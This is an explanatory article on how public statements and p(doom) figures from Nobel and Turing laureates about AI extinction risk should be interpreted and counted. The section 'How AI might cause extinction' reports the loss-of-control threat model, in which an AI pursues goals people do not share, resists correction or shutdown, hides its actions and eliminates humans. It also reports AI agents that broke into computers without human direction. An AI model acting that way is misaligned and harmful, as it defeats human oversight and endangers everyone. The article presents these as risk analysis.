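# Nobel and Turing laureates on extinction risk from AI, and how to count their endorsements fairly

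## The prizes, the claim and the terms

Several scientists who hold the highest prizes in physics and computing have warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might cause human extinction. Others with the same prizes think the danger is remote or the idea is confused. Campaigners and journalists often cite those who warn. ControlAI, in *What is AI Extinction Risk?*, attributes the concern to "hundreds of the top AI scientists, Nobel Prize winners" and the heads of the largest AI companies. ControlAI is an advocacy group that wants a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, also cited prizewinners when it published a one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names two winners of the Turing Award, often called the Nobel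 Prize of computing, in the first sentence.

A claim such as "Nobel laureates warn that AI could end humanity" raises two questions. The first is whether identifiable laureates put their names to that proposition and not to a milder one. The second is what their endorsement would show if they did. Even an accurate headline can give a reader little reason to worry if the laureates in it know no more about AI than the reader does. The underlying argument may also be good even when a headline misreports who said what.

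Checking the truth of such a headline takes some care. Sunil (2026), in *Nobel Prize winners, former Google CEO sound alarm on AI*, reported that more than 200 economists and technology leaders, including 16 Nobel laureates, had warned that AI could reshape the global economy. A person could sign that warning without believing that AI might cause extinction. In the same month, participants in a meeting at the Vatican adopted the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), a declaration on both AI and nuclear weapons. The OECD's *Scientists and Nobel Laureates Warn of Catastrophic AI Risks, Urge Global Regulation* (2025), a machine-written summary on an OECD website, refers to "catastrophic" risks in its headline and "existential threats" in its text, but names no laureate in either.

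The date of a prize also matters. ControlAI's *Top AI experts say AI poses an extinction risk* lists the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton as "Nobel Prize Winner" among the people who signed the 2023 statement, but he won his Nobel in October 2024. When he signed, he held only the Turing Award.

### What the prizes reward, and who decides

Alfred Nobel established the Nobel Prizes in his 1895 will. He left one prize to whoever had made the most important "discovery or invention" in physics, and others for chemistry, physiology or medicine, literature and peace. Under the Nobel Foundation's statutes, no more than three people may share a prize, and a work qualifies only if "experience or expert scrutiny" has found it to be of outstanding importance. Each awarding body may also honour an institution or association. The organisation is then the laureate, so a count of individual laureates should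 leave out the person who collects the medal on its behalf.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences chooses the winners in physics and chemistry. Nobel Prize Outreach's *Nomination and selection of physics laureates* sets out the yearly timetable. In September the Academy's physics committee, nominally five voting members plus some adjuncts, invites thousands of professors and other scholars to propose names. Earlier physics laureates may also propose names, but not their own. After the January deadline, the committee draws up a list of candidates, sends it to outside experts in the spring, and writes a report over the summer. The Academy's physicists discuss the report at two meetings. In early October the full Academy decides by majority vote, and nobody can appeal the decision. The nominations and the experts' opinions stay secret for at least fifty years, and under the statutes the Academy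 may not record or reveal any disagreement.

Nobel wanted to reward work from the preceding year. That wish has always been in tension with the demand for proof, because original work tends to meet resistance before it is accepted, as The Scientist described in *Science Has Partly Outgrown Nobel's Vision Of The Prizes*. In practice, proof has taken priority. The statutes allow a prize for older work whose significance has only recently become apparent, and the gap can be very long. Fattaruso (2026), in *Francis Halzen to receive 2026 Nobel Prize in Physics*, traced the latest physics prize to Halzen's 1988 sketch of how to use Antarctic ice to detect neutrinos, particles that hardly interact with ordinary matter. The observatory that grew out of the sketch first detected high-energy neutrinos in 2013, thirteen years before the prize.

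The Turing Award is younger than the Nobel Prizes and has a lighter procedure. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, founded it in 1966 and gives it every year, now with $1 million from Google. ACM (2024) says it recognizes "contributions of a technical nature" that are of lasting and major importance to computing. The rules for nominators are narrower. Under the 2024 call for nominations, which the University of Guelph circulated, the long-term influence of a person's work counts, but one particular technical achievement must be the principal claim to the award. The same rule appears in Communications of the ACM's *ACM A.M. Turing Award Nominations Solicited*, the call for the 2008 award.

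A small committee chooses the Turing Award winners. According to an older account in Communications of the ACM, the association's magazine, ACM's president appoints the members of its award committees, each committee sets its own working rules, and the Turing committee meets in person for a day each year. Committee members' names are public, but nominees' names are not. ACM's list of members includes past winners such as Avi Wigderson, as well as Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and one of the better-known people warning about extinction. His membership doesn't make the award a verdict on extinction risk, because the committee must still honour a technical achievement.

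Both prizes reward a specific piece of past work. Neither committee is responsible for judging how well a candidate predicts the future. A forecast about superintelligence could hardly meet the standard in the Nobel statutes, since no one has any experience of superintelligence yet. A laureate may still have unusually good judgment about what AI will do, but showing that requires evidence other than the prize.

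### Why physics and computing overlap

Most Nobel Prizes in Physics reward work unrelated to AI, but the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave the 2024 prize to John Hopfield of Princeton University and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto for discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks. These networks consist of many simple units, or nodes, joined by connections that training makes stronger or weaker. The Academy's *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024) explains how the work drew on physics.

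Hopfield borrowed the mathematics that physicists use for atomic spin, the property that makes each atom a tiny magnet. The energy of a collection of spins depends on how they are arranged. Hopfield gave his network an energy in the same sense, and set the connections so that the images he wanted to store had low energy. Given a damaged image, the network updates its nodes step by step, lowering the energy, until it settles on the stored image most like the damaged one. Hinton built on this with the Boltzmann machine, which uses statistical physics, the study of systems made of many similar parts. The machine learns from examples which features are typical of a kind of data, and can then classify images or generate new ones of the same type. Both men did this work from the 1980s onward.

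A day later the Academy announced a chemistry prize that also rewarded work on AI. Half went to David Baker for designing new proteins. The other half went jointly to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind, who in 2020 had presented AlphaFold2, an AI model that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They cracked the code for proteins’ amazing structures* (2024), they have used it to predict the structure of virtually all of the 200 million proteins that researchers have identified. Because Hassabis is both a chemistry laureate and the head of a leading AI laboratory, his name often appears in lists of prize-winners on AI risk.

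The Academy's two announcements are about benefits and contain no warning. GZERO Media's *What two Nobel Prizes mean for AI* (2024) likewise treated the prizes as a celebration of AI at its best and attributed the warning to Hinton himself, who gave it to CNN after winning.

Hinton also matters because he holds both prizes. ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019) records that he shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, for breakthroughs that made deep neural networks (networks with many layers) a critical part of computing. Anyone who adds a list of Nobel laureates to a list of Turing laureates will count him twice. His warning is the most famous from a physics laureate, but he is a computer scientist, so it is little evidence of what physicists think. The Turing Award also recognizes work that involves physics. The 2025 award went to Charles Bennett and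 Gilles Brassard, who in 1984 introduced a way of sharing secret keys whose security rests on the laws of physics. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation's *Congratulations to 2025 ACM A.M. Turing Award Recipients* places their field where physics and computer science meet.

### Extinction, catastrophe and p(doom)

Extinction risk is the chance that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans. Existential risk also includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control over what happens to them. Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm short of either, such as a cyber attack or an engineered disease that kills millions before societies recover.

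People rarely keep these three meanings separate in public statements. In 2024, three Turing Award winners and other scientists signed an open letter that, as Fortune (2024) reported, contained the phrase "catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity". A signatory could have had any of the three meanings in mind.

The differences matter because a sensible person can accept one claim and reject the next. Imagine a physicist who sorts the possible effects of AI over this century into four outcomes that exclude each other, and gives each a probability:

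| Worst outcome from AI this century | Kind of risk | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None of those below | none | 65% |
| Very large harm, then recovery | catastrophic | 30% |
| People survive but lose control for good | existential | 4% |
| Everyone dies | extinction, and so also existential | 1% |

This physicist takes catastrophic risk very seriously and could honestly sign a letter about it. The same physicist puts extinction risk at 1% and existential risk at 5% (the 1% for extinction plus 4% for other existential catastrophes), and might well tell a reporter that AI is not going to wipe us out. Extinction is one form of existential catastrophe, so a consistent person's figure for extinction can't be higher than their figure for existential risk over the same period. No such rule links either figure to the one for catastrophic risk.

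Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, defines "p(doom)" as a best guess at the probability of an existential catastrophe or doomsday scenario, and adds that some people use it to mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Depending on the meaning, the physicist could truthfully give a p(doom) of 1%, 5% or, if every catastrophe counts as doom, 35%. The answer also depends on the time span, because the chance of something happening within ten years can't exceed the chance of it happening this century.

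Real quotations have the same problem. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25%, a figure that Axios lists alongside other people's p(doom). ControlAI's *Extinction from AI* quotes two of his remarks that help clarify the figure. In one, he considers the fear that AI could destroy humanity and sees no reason "in principle" why it couldn't. In the other, he talks about his "chance" of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". That outcome is broader than extinction, so a headline that gave his figure as the odds of human extinction would overstate what he said.

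Superintelligence is also a separate question, about what AI will be able to do. A laureate may expect it soon and welcome it, or may think it generations away, or impossible, and still fear what people will do with weaker systems.

### How AI might cause extinction

People who worry about extinction usually describe two routes, misuse by humans and loss of control over the AI itself. In the first, somebody uses a very capable system to make a biological weapon, say, or to attack a society's infrastructure. The argument about loss of control has more steps. Developers build systems more capable than people, perhaps quickly, because AI has begun to help design its own successors. Such a system ends up pursuing goals that differ from what people want. It resists correction or shutdown, since being switched off would get in the way of those goals, and it is good enough at planning and hiding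 its actions to succeed. Finally, it removes humans as an obstacle. Russell, in an interview that appeared in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, suggested that it might use robots to make and spread new pathogens, or hack early-warning systems and persuade people to start a nuclear war. He also said that we should not expect to foresee the method, any more than chimpanzees could list the ways humans might wipe them out. Hinton's examples, in International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), are similar: designed viruses, cyber attacks, and chaos that an AI causes "just by talking to people". Russell said he did not mean current systems, and thought human misuse the greater risk over the next year or two. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as Axios summarised it, did not find today's systems capable of making humanity lose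 control, although AI agents have already broken into other organisations' computers without human direction. A sceptic can avoid the conclusion of the loss-of-control argument by rejecting any one of its steps. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told the reporter who interviewed Russell that the situation is "still controllable", and called percentage estimates of doom "absolutely unscientific".

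## What signatories of AI statements agree to

Since 2023, laureates have signed at least six joint statements about AI. Only one, a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), uses the word "extinction" in stating what the signers want or believe. The others concern a ban on superintelligence, international limits on AI, nuclear weapons, the economy and the conduct of one company.

To compare them, it helps to separate five things a person might endorse in public:

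| Kind of endorsement | Example |
|---|---|
| Concern | "AI could do serious harm." |
| Policy | "Governments should ban this kind of AI." |
| Possibility | "AI could cause human extinction." |
| Priority | "Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority." |
| Probability | "The chance of extinction from AI this century is 5%." |

The table runs roughly from the vaguest claim to the most exact, but a person can accept any of these and reject the one below it. Someone can also see risks in AI and still oppose a call for policy action, as the economist John Cochrane did. When colleagues called on policymakers to act now on AI, Cochrane didn't dispute that AI might have big effects and carry risks, but he objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). He added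 that the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it.

A person can also support a policy for reasons unrelated to extinction. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt signed the call to ban superintelligence. In the organiser's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), he complained about AI that imitates humans, grooms children and makes money from ads.

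Someone may think AI could cause human extinction, as a giant asteroid could, and still want money spent on malaria instead, because they think the chance is tiny or that nobody knows how to reduce it.

Calling extinction risk from AI a priority doesn't reveal how likely a signer thinks extinction is. Suppose a signer puts the chance of extinction from AI this century at 0.1%. With about eight billion people alive, that is an expected loss of eight million lives (0.001 × 8 billion), before counting anyone not yet born. This signer could reasonably want governments to work on the problem, and could sign the same statement as someone who puts the chance at 50%.

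A person who calls reducing extinction risk a priority also accepts that extinction is possible, because nobody can consistently want to reduce a risk they think is zero. But a person who states a probability of extinction need not think the risk is a priority, since someone who says "one in a million" may consider the topic a waste of time.

### The sentence on extinction

The Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023, after verifying the signatories by email or personal contact. Signatories agree that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other risks that threaten whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

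A signer must therefore believe that AI could cause extinction, and that reducing the chance deserves attention worldwide. Someone who thinks the idea is confused couldn't honestly sign. But signing didn't commit anyone to a method of reducing the risk, or to a view about who should do the work, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI who signed the sentence, called it a statement of principles in *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, and thought it was obviously not a request for a pause or for any particular law. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed and went on building more capable systems. This doesn't contradict the sentence, though critics may find it hypocritical.

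The word "alongside" puts AI on the same list of priorities as nuclear war but leaves open how likely each is to kill everyone. Yet the Center for AI Safety headlined its own press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". ControlAI says on a campaign page that the top experts "explicitly warned that AI poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war", then quotes the statement, which contains no such comparison. A signer might think nuclear war far more likely than an AI catastrophe and still put both on the list, for instance because so few people work on AI risk that extra effort there would achieve more.

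### Calls for bans and limits

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, launched the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. FLI's page for the release is now dated 27 March 2026, but AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) covered the launch on 22 October 2025. Signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which should not be lifted before there is both broad scientific consensus that the work will be done safely and controllably and strong public support.

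Extinction appears only in the preamble, where FLI wrote that the AI companies' goal of building superintelligence "has raised concerns" about economic obsolescence, losses of freedom and control, national security risks "and even potential human extinction". That accurately describes what worries people, and a signer can agree with it without sharing every worry on the list. Many readers will have seen a stronger version, such as the Daily Beast's *'Godfathers of AI' Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*, which said that the signers wanted a ban "over fears it could lead to" extinction. This may be fair to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the "godfathers" in the headline, who have both talked about such dangers elsewhere. But the story also covers Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and political strategist Steve Bannon, and readers can't tell from their signatures alone whether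 they fear extinction, unemployment or something else.

A signer must believe that developing superintelligence under present conditions would be bad enough to prohibit, but need not be sure that superintelligence can be built. Futurism's *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon* takes the statement to imply that it can, and notes that some experts doubt this or think it a long way off. That reading is natural but a little too strict, because a person who expects superintelligence in fifty years, or isn't sure that it is possible, can still support a ban and gives up very little by doing so. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about the statement's loudest opponents, who mostly don't expect superintelligence within a few years and so should expect a ban to change little in the meantime.

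Even the definition of what would be banned varies slightly. The preamble describes AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", whereas Hardin defines superintelligence in the press release as AI that can do so at "most cognitive tasks", which would cover more systems.

In September 2025, a month before the superintelligence statement, the nonprofits French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the United Nations General Assembly. They use "red line" to mean a ban on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. The signers want governments to conclude "an international agreement on red lines for AI", with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

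The call for AI red lines doesn't mention extinction. Its opening paragraphs list engineered pandemics, disinformation, manipulation of children, mass unemployment and human rights violations, and add that many experts expect human control over AI to become harder. A signatory needs to be concerned about some of this and want an international agreement, but needn't favour any particular red line, because the campaign doesn't endorse any. Its examples range from AI that can launch nuclear weapons or copy itself without permission to AI that passes itself off as human. The organisers warn that their answers to common questions may not capture every signatory's views.

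People with different concerns can sign the same statement, as the signers' comments show. Stuart Russell wrote that world powers must make sure that the arrival of highly capable AI isn't the last event in human history. Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, named "epistemic chaos, engineered pandemics, and systematic human rights violation". Russell is plainly talking about extinction. Ressa may be thinking of it too, but her examples are all lesser disasters.

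The Rome Declaration, from the Vatican meeting of July 2026, comes closer to addressing extinction risk from AI, through its concern with nuclear war. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, counted more than 200 participants, among them Nobel laureates, nuclear weapons experts, religious leaders and staff of the AI companies. Their best-known demand is for a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI into the systems that command and launch nuclear weapons. They also oppose fully automated recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement, unless people can monitor and halt it. They call for mechanisms for a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI, and for the verified elimination of nuclear weapons. A year earlier, at a similar assembly in Chicago on preventing nuclear war, laureates asked states for more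 dialogue about what AI means for science, law and the military.

The phrase closest to extinction in the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's declaration is "nuclear weapons, ungoverned AI, and other existential threats". It appears near the end of a principle about young leaders, education and shared data, so the drafters probably did not mean it as their main claim. The declaration ends with a line about human survival being at stake. The preamble describes how AI could create this danger inside nuclear systems, by leaving people little time for judgment in a crisis or by replacing their judgment. Pugwash, a scientists' organisation that helped to run the meeting, gives a similar account in *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026), where it describes the meeting's purpose as dealing with how AI and nuclear weapons together "create new existential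 risks".

A reader who holds a signer to every phrase of the declaration can conclude that the signer regards ungoverned AI as an existential threat, but not that he or she expects a superintelligence to escape control. The participants adopted the declaration as a body, which shows less about any one of them than a signature would, because a person can attend a conference and dislike a clause in its final document. Juan Manuel Santos and Denis Mukwege, both winners of the peace prize, went further and signed the text at the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly.

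### The economy and one company

Three days before the participants in Rome finished, a group of economists released a much milder text. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) dates it 13 July. Its first claim is that "AI may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". The signers think this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The only risk they name is "large-scale job displacement". They want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the change and build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" for it.

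The statement does not cover extinction or loss of control. The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* notes that all its claims about what AI will do are conditional ("may", "could") and that the signers propose no specific policies. A signer must believe that a very large economic change is possible and that preparing for it is urgent. UVA Darden (2026), the business school where Korinek teaches, described the statement as one contribution to an unsettled debate about the pace, scale and consequences of the change.

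The latest of the six texts, the MisAnthropic Statement, is about the AI company Anthropic. CAIS published it on 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) quotes its central line: "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". ABC Color's *Científicos y juristas advierten que Anthropic no es segura* (2026) quotes the text in Spanish. In it, the signers also accuse Anthropic of using an image of safety to attract investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its safety commitments and lobbying for rules that benefit only itself.

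Signing this statement expresses a judgment about Anthropic's conduct, which people with opposite views about AI can share. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that supporters of both slower and faster AI development backed the statement. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) highlights one signer, Guillaume Verdon, a leading voice of accelerationism, the movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible. An accelerationist may well object to Anthropic because it lobbies for regulation, without fearing extinction from AI.

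The organisers fear that recursive self-improvement could produce an AI far beyond human intelligence with no assurance that it would act in people's interests, as they argue in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #86*. But the signers signed the statement, not the newsletter. The statement attributes its warning to Anthropic, which it says "warns that recursively self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape human control". Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded FLI, likewise credited Anthropic's leaders with the warning when he commented to The National on systems that "could cause human extinction within a decade".

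The superintelligence preamble and the Red Lines call both present the worst possible outcomes as other people's concerns, or as what "many experts" warn of. A signer therefore agrees that these warnings exist, but may not agree that they are right.

Taken at their minimum, the six texts commit every signer to the following:

| Statement | Where extinction appears | What every signer must accept |
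|---|---|---|
| CAIS sentence, May 2023 | In the sentence itself | Possibility and priority |
| Red Lines call, September 2025 | Nowhere in the call | Concern, and a policy (an international agreement on limits) |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | In the preamble only | A policy (a ban until two conditions hold) |
| Rome Declaration, July 2026 | Not by name, though one clause lists "ungoverned AI" among existential threats | Concern, and several policies on AI and nuclear weapons |
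| "We Must Act Now", July 2026 | Nowhere | Concern about the economy, and an unspecified policy response |
| CAIS statement on Anthropic, November 2026 | In one signer's comment to the press | A judgment about Anthropic |

None of them contains a probability.

### Why people sign

Signing a statement requires only a minimum of agreement, and many signers believe much more than that minimum. The most useful evidence on this comes from an older letter, in which FLI called in March 2023 for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter described existential risks, and more than 50,000 people signed it in under two months. In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked some of the earliest signatories why they signed.

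Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec wrote the paper for a course while they were students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They sent 143 emails to the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and to nearly every early signatory with a connection to MIT. They asked each person for a half-hour interview and offered questionnaires to those without the time. Thirty-seven people contributed (26% of the emails sent), 21 of them through interviews.

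Struckman and Kupiec report that a large majority of the signatories they studied did not envision the apocalyptic scenario described in parts of the letter. They give no figure for that majority, and neither questionnaire included a question about extinction. The closest question was whether AI that unintentionally pursues the wrong goals is a greater concern than AI that people use maliciously. The finding therefore depends on how they interpreted the interviews and written comments.

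Almost none of the signatories who answered had much hope of a pause when they signed. They hoped the letter would give cautious developers an excuse to slow down, get regulators moving, or make the public pay attention. Their own worries included scams, propaganda, lost jobs and the concentration of power. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", but valued the letter as the first public statement by many technology leaders that AI is too important to leave to the free market. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong, but saw that the letter could make an impact with the public. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

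A few did share the fear of extinction. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, argued that even a 1% chance of AI eradicating humankind would be reason enough not to pursue AI. Andrew Barto, who later won the Turing Award, is harder to classify. He worried that a system will optimise the objective it was given instead of what people really want, which is one step in the argument about loss of control. He also talked about political manipulation and about releasing products to the public without normal engineering caution. Barto's signature on the CAIS statement, unlike his signature on the pause letter, is evidence about his view of extinction.

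It would be a mistake to apply this study's "large majority" to the CAIS signatories. Struckman and Kupiec say that their sample was very small and biased. People with reservations may have been especially keen to explain themselves, which would make disagreement look more common than it was. The pause letter was also long and made many separate claims, so signatories had more to disagree with. The CAIS statement is a single sentence about extinction, so its signatories can hardly say that they overlooked that claim.

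For the later texts, the evidence is mostly what signers have said in public. This evidence is weaker because organisers choose which comments to publish, but it still shows that signers' views differ widely. Two Nobel laureates in economics who signed "We Must Act Now" are an example. Michael Spence stressed how uncertain the size and timing of the effects are and called for research, while Daron Acemoglu wants to redirect the technology altogether. In a post that Axios quoted, Acemoglu described the industry's main goal, artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in every area), as in effect "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work".

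People signed the superintelligence statement for a similar mix of reasons. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, signed because he found it "basically common sense". Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, would have written a different statement but signed because he didn't want to quarrel over small differences. Tristan Harris, who runs the Center for Humane Technology, hoped that the leaders of the United States and China would take notice.

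### What short texts are for

Organisers don't deny that their texts leave a lot out. CAIS wrote in the introduction to its one-sentence statement that people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that keeping the statement short was meant to make this easier. It also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take such risks seriously. FLI gave the same reason for its statement on superintelligence.

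In the technical sense, a fact is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. Ten researchers in a department might all privately worry about extinction while each expects the other nine to laugh. They keep quiet, and their silence confirms what each expected. If all ten names appear on a public list, they can all talk about the worry, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI or needs to change their estimate of the danger. A list can only do this if people with quite different estimates are willing to sign, which is a good reason to leave estimates out of the statement.

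The main objection has been that vague wording lets signatories avoid the problems a concrete proposal would raise. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argued that any concrete version of the ban on superintelligence "would not feel nice to sign". He said that without worldwide enforcement somebody would build superintelligence anyway, and that a body strong enough to prevent this would itself be dangerous. The blogger Scott Alexander answered that people can first establish that they care and then work out a plan. Tegmark said campaigners were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to carry out.

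Ball's point about policy is fair, because whether the ban is a good idea depends partly on how hard it is to enforce. But the two sides hardly disagree about what a signature shows. Both accept that the text leaves the details open.

Some supporters say that leaving things out makes a statement easier to sign. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research if necessary. Mowshowitz, who would have been more explicit about existential risk, praised the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* for omitting the full scope of the threat, because people could then sign "without having to endorse a particular view of the risks we face". Axios similarly said the economists got such broad agreement by keeping their statement "tight and vague".

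It is hard to justify reporting a signature as a forecast. If organisers attract more names by leaving a belief out of the text, a journalist can't later count those names as evidence for the belief. CAIS's stated aim supports the headline "laureates take the risk of extinction from AI seriously", at least for those who signed its sentence, but not "laureates predict extinction" or "laureates think extinction likely". A signature on any of the other five texts doesn't by itself support even the first headline.

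A CAIS signature seems to be some evidence that the signer doesn't consider the chance of extinction negligible, since few people would sign a sentence that lists AI next to nuclear war if they thought the chance was one in a billion. But the signer's estimate could still be 0.1% or 50%, and a reader needs the signer's own words to find out which.

A signature also shows only what someone endorsed when they signed. Mowshowitz thinks many people have become less sensible about AI risk since 2023, and suggests asking the CAIS signatories whether they would reaffirm the statement. He also writes that for years after the pause letter, opponents used it to mock anyone who raised the dangers of advanced AI and claimed, usually wrongly, that all such people must have wanted a pause. Researchers who expect that kind of treatment have a reason not to sign the next statement, even if they fully agree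 with it.

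## Physics laureates who have warned about advanced AI

Geoffrey Hinton is the physics laureate whose own words on extinction are easiest to find. He left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the dangers of AI, and interviewers have been asking him ever since how likely he thinks disaster is. His usual answer for more than two years has been 10 to 20%, but he hasn't always used that range for the same outcome.

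### Hinton's numbers

| Date | Occasion | Figure | Outcome | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | CBS interview | None | AI wipes out humanity | None |
| June 2024 | Session with METR | Over 50% himself, 10 to 20% after allowing for other people's views | "Existential threat" | None |
| December 2024 | BBC Radio 4 | 10 to 20% | Extinction, as the press reported it | 30 years |
| April 2025 | CBS interview | 10 to 20% | AI takes control | None |
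| August 2025 | Ai4 conference | 10 to 20% | AI wipes out humanity | After superintelligence arrives |
| 9 September 2026 | BBC Newsnight | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | 10 years |
| September 2026 | NDTV interview | 10 to 20% | Catastrophic harm | None |

Geoffrey Hinton at first refused to give a number. When a CBS interviewer asked him for the chances of AI wiping out humanity, he laughed and put them between "naught percent and 100 percent". According to the transcript in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, he added only that it was "not inconceivable".

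He later settled on 10%, and in December 2024 the press reported that he had raised it. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, described his new estimate as a 10 to 20% chance of human extinction over the next three decades, up from 10%. His answers on BBC Radio 4 were less dramatic. When asked whether he had changed his mind about a potential AI apocalypse, he replied, "Not really, 10% to 20%." When asked whether the odds had gone up, he said, "If anything." He had given the same range six months earlier.

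Hinton's most revealing estimate probably came in a question-and-answer session with METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, which posted the recording on 27 June 2024. He said he actually thinks the existential risk is more than 50%, but doesn't say so because other people think it is lower. He said a plausible figure that took account of the opinions of everybody he knows would be 10 to 20%.

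It is reasonable for Hinton to move his estimate towards those of well-informed colleagues who disagree with him. Suppose his own figure is 50% and the people he respects average 5%. If he gives his own view a fifth of the weight and theirs four fifths, he ends up at 14% (0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5%). He hasn't published any such weights, so the example only shows how a personal view of 50% can fit with his estimate of 10 to 20%. The higher figure is how dangerous things look to him, and the lower one is his best guess after allowing for being wrong. Because the lower figure already includes his colleagues' views, averaging it with their estimates counts them twice.

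Campaigners sometimes use only Hinton's higher figure. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an If Anyone Builds It web page that accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, quotes his "more than 50 percent". It accurately introduces the figure as a personal estimate but omits the lower one he gave immediately afterward.

In a second CBS interview, in April 2025, Hinton gave the usual range of 10 to 20%, but for the chance that AI will "take over" (Nolan, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub*). He called this a "wild guess". He was much more confident that the chance was between 1% and 99%, and thought nearly all experts would agree. A takeover is an existential catastrophe if it is permanent, but it needn't kill anyone.

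That August he spoke at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, where he put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, according to Digital Watch's *Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could destroy humanity*. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, adds that the figure applies once superintelligence exists. If there were a 70% chance of anyone building superintelligence in the next thirty years, and weaker AI couldn't cause extinction, the overall chance in that period would be at most 7 to 14%.

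Hinton discussed the risk of extinction from AI on Newsnight in September 2026, the day after a researcher called Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could "kill us all" by the end of the decade. The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, asked him whether he put the risk of AI wiping out everyone within ten years above 10%, as NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reported. Hinton said nobody knew how to estimate it, but that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". He called a figure of only 1% a "very foolish" assumption, and confirmed his answer when Derbyshire repeated it.

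So Hinton judged somebody else's number to be reasonable, which is weaker than making a forecast. He also talked about 10%, whereas NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports in its opening sentence that he endorsed a prediction of *more* than 10%.

If we treat the remark as a forecast, it is gloomier than the one from December 2024. A steady risk of 10% per decade adds up to 27% over thirty years (1 − 0.9³). The two forecasts are still compatible if most of the danger falls in the first decade, and Hinton does seem to think the outcome will become clear quite soon. iefimerida's *«Ίσως τελικά η ανθρωπότητα να ήταν καλύτερα χωρίς την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη»*, a Greek report of his November 2026 interview with the Guardian, says he expects to know within ten years, or sooner, whether people can manage the risks.

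Geoffrey Hinton's shortening timelines are probably for AI that is smarter than people, though some readers may have taken them as dates for extinction. Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026) reported that he said on Newsnight that he used to think 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less. In May 2023 he told the New York Times that he had once thought smarter-than-human AI was 30 to 50 years away. If superintelligence comes sooner, there is less time to prepare for it, but that doesn't mean extinction would happen when it arrives.

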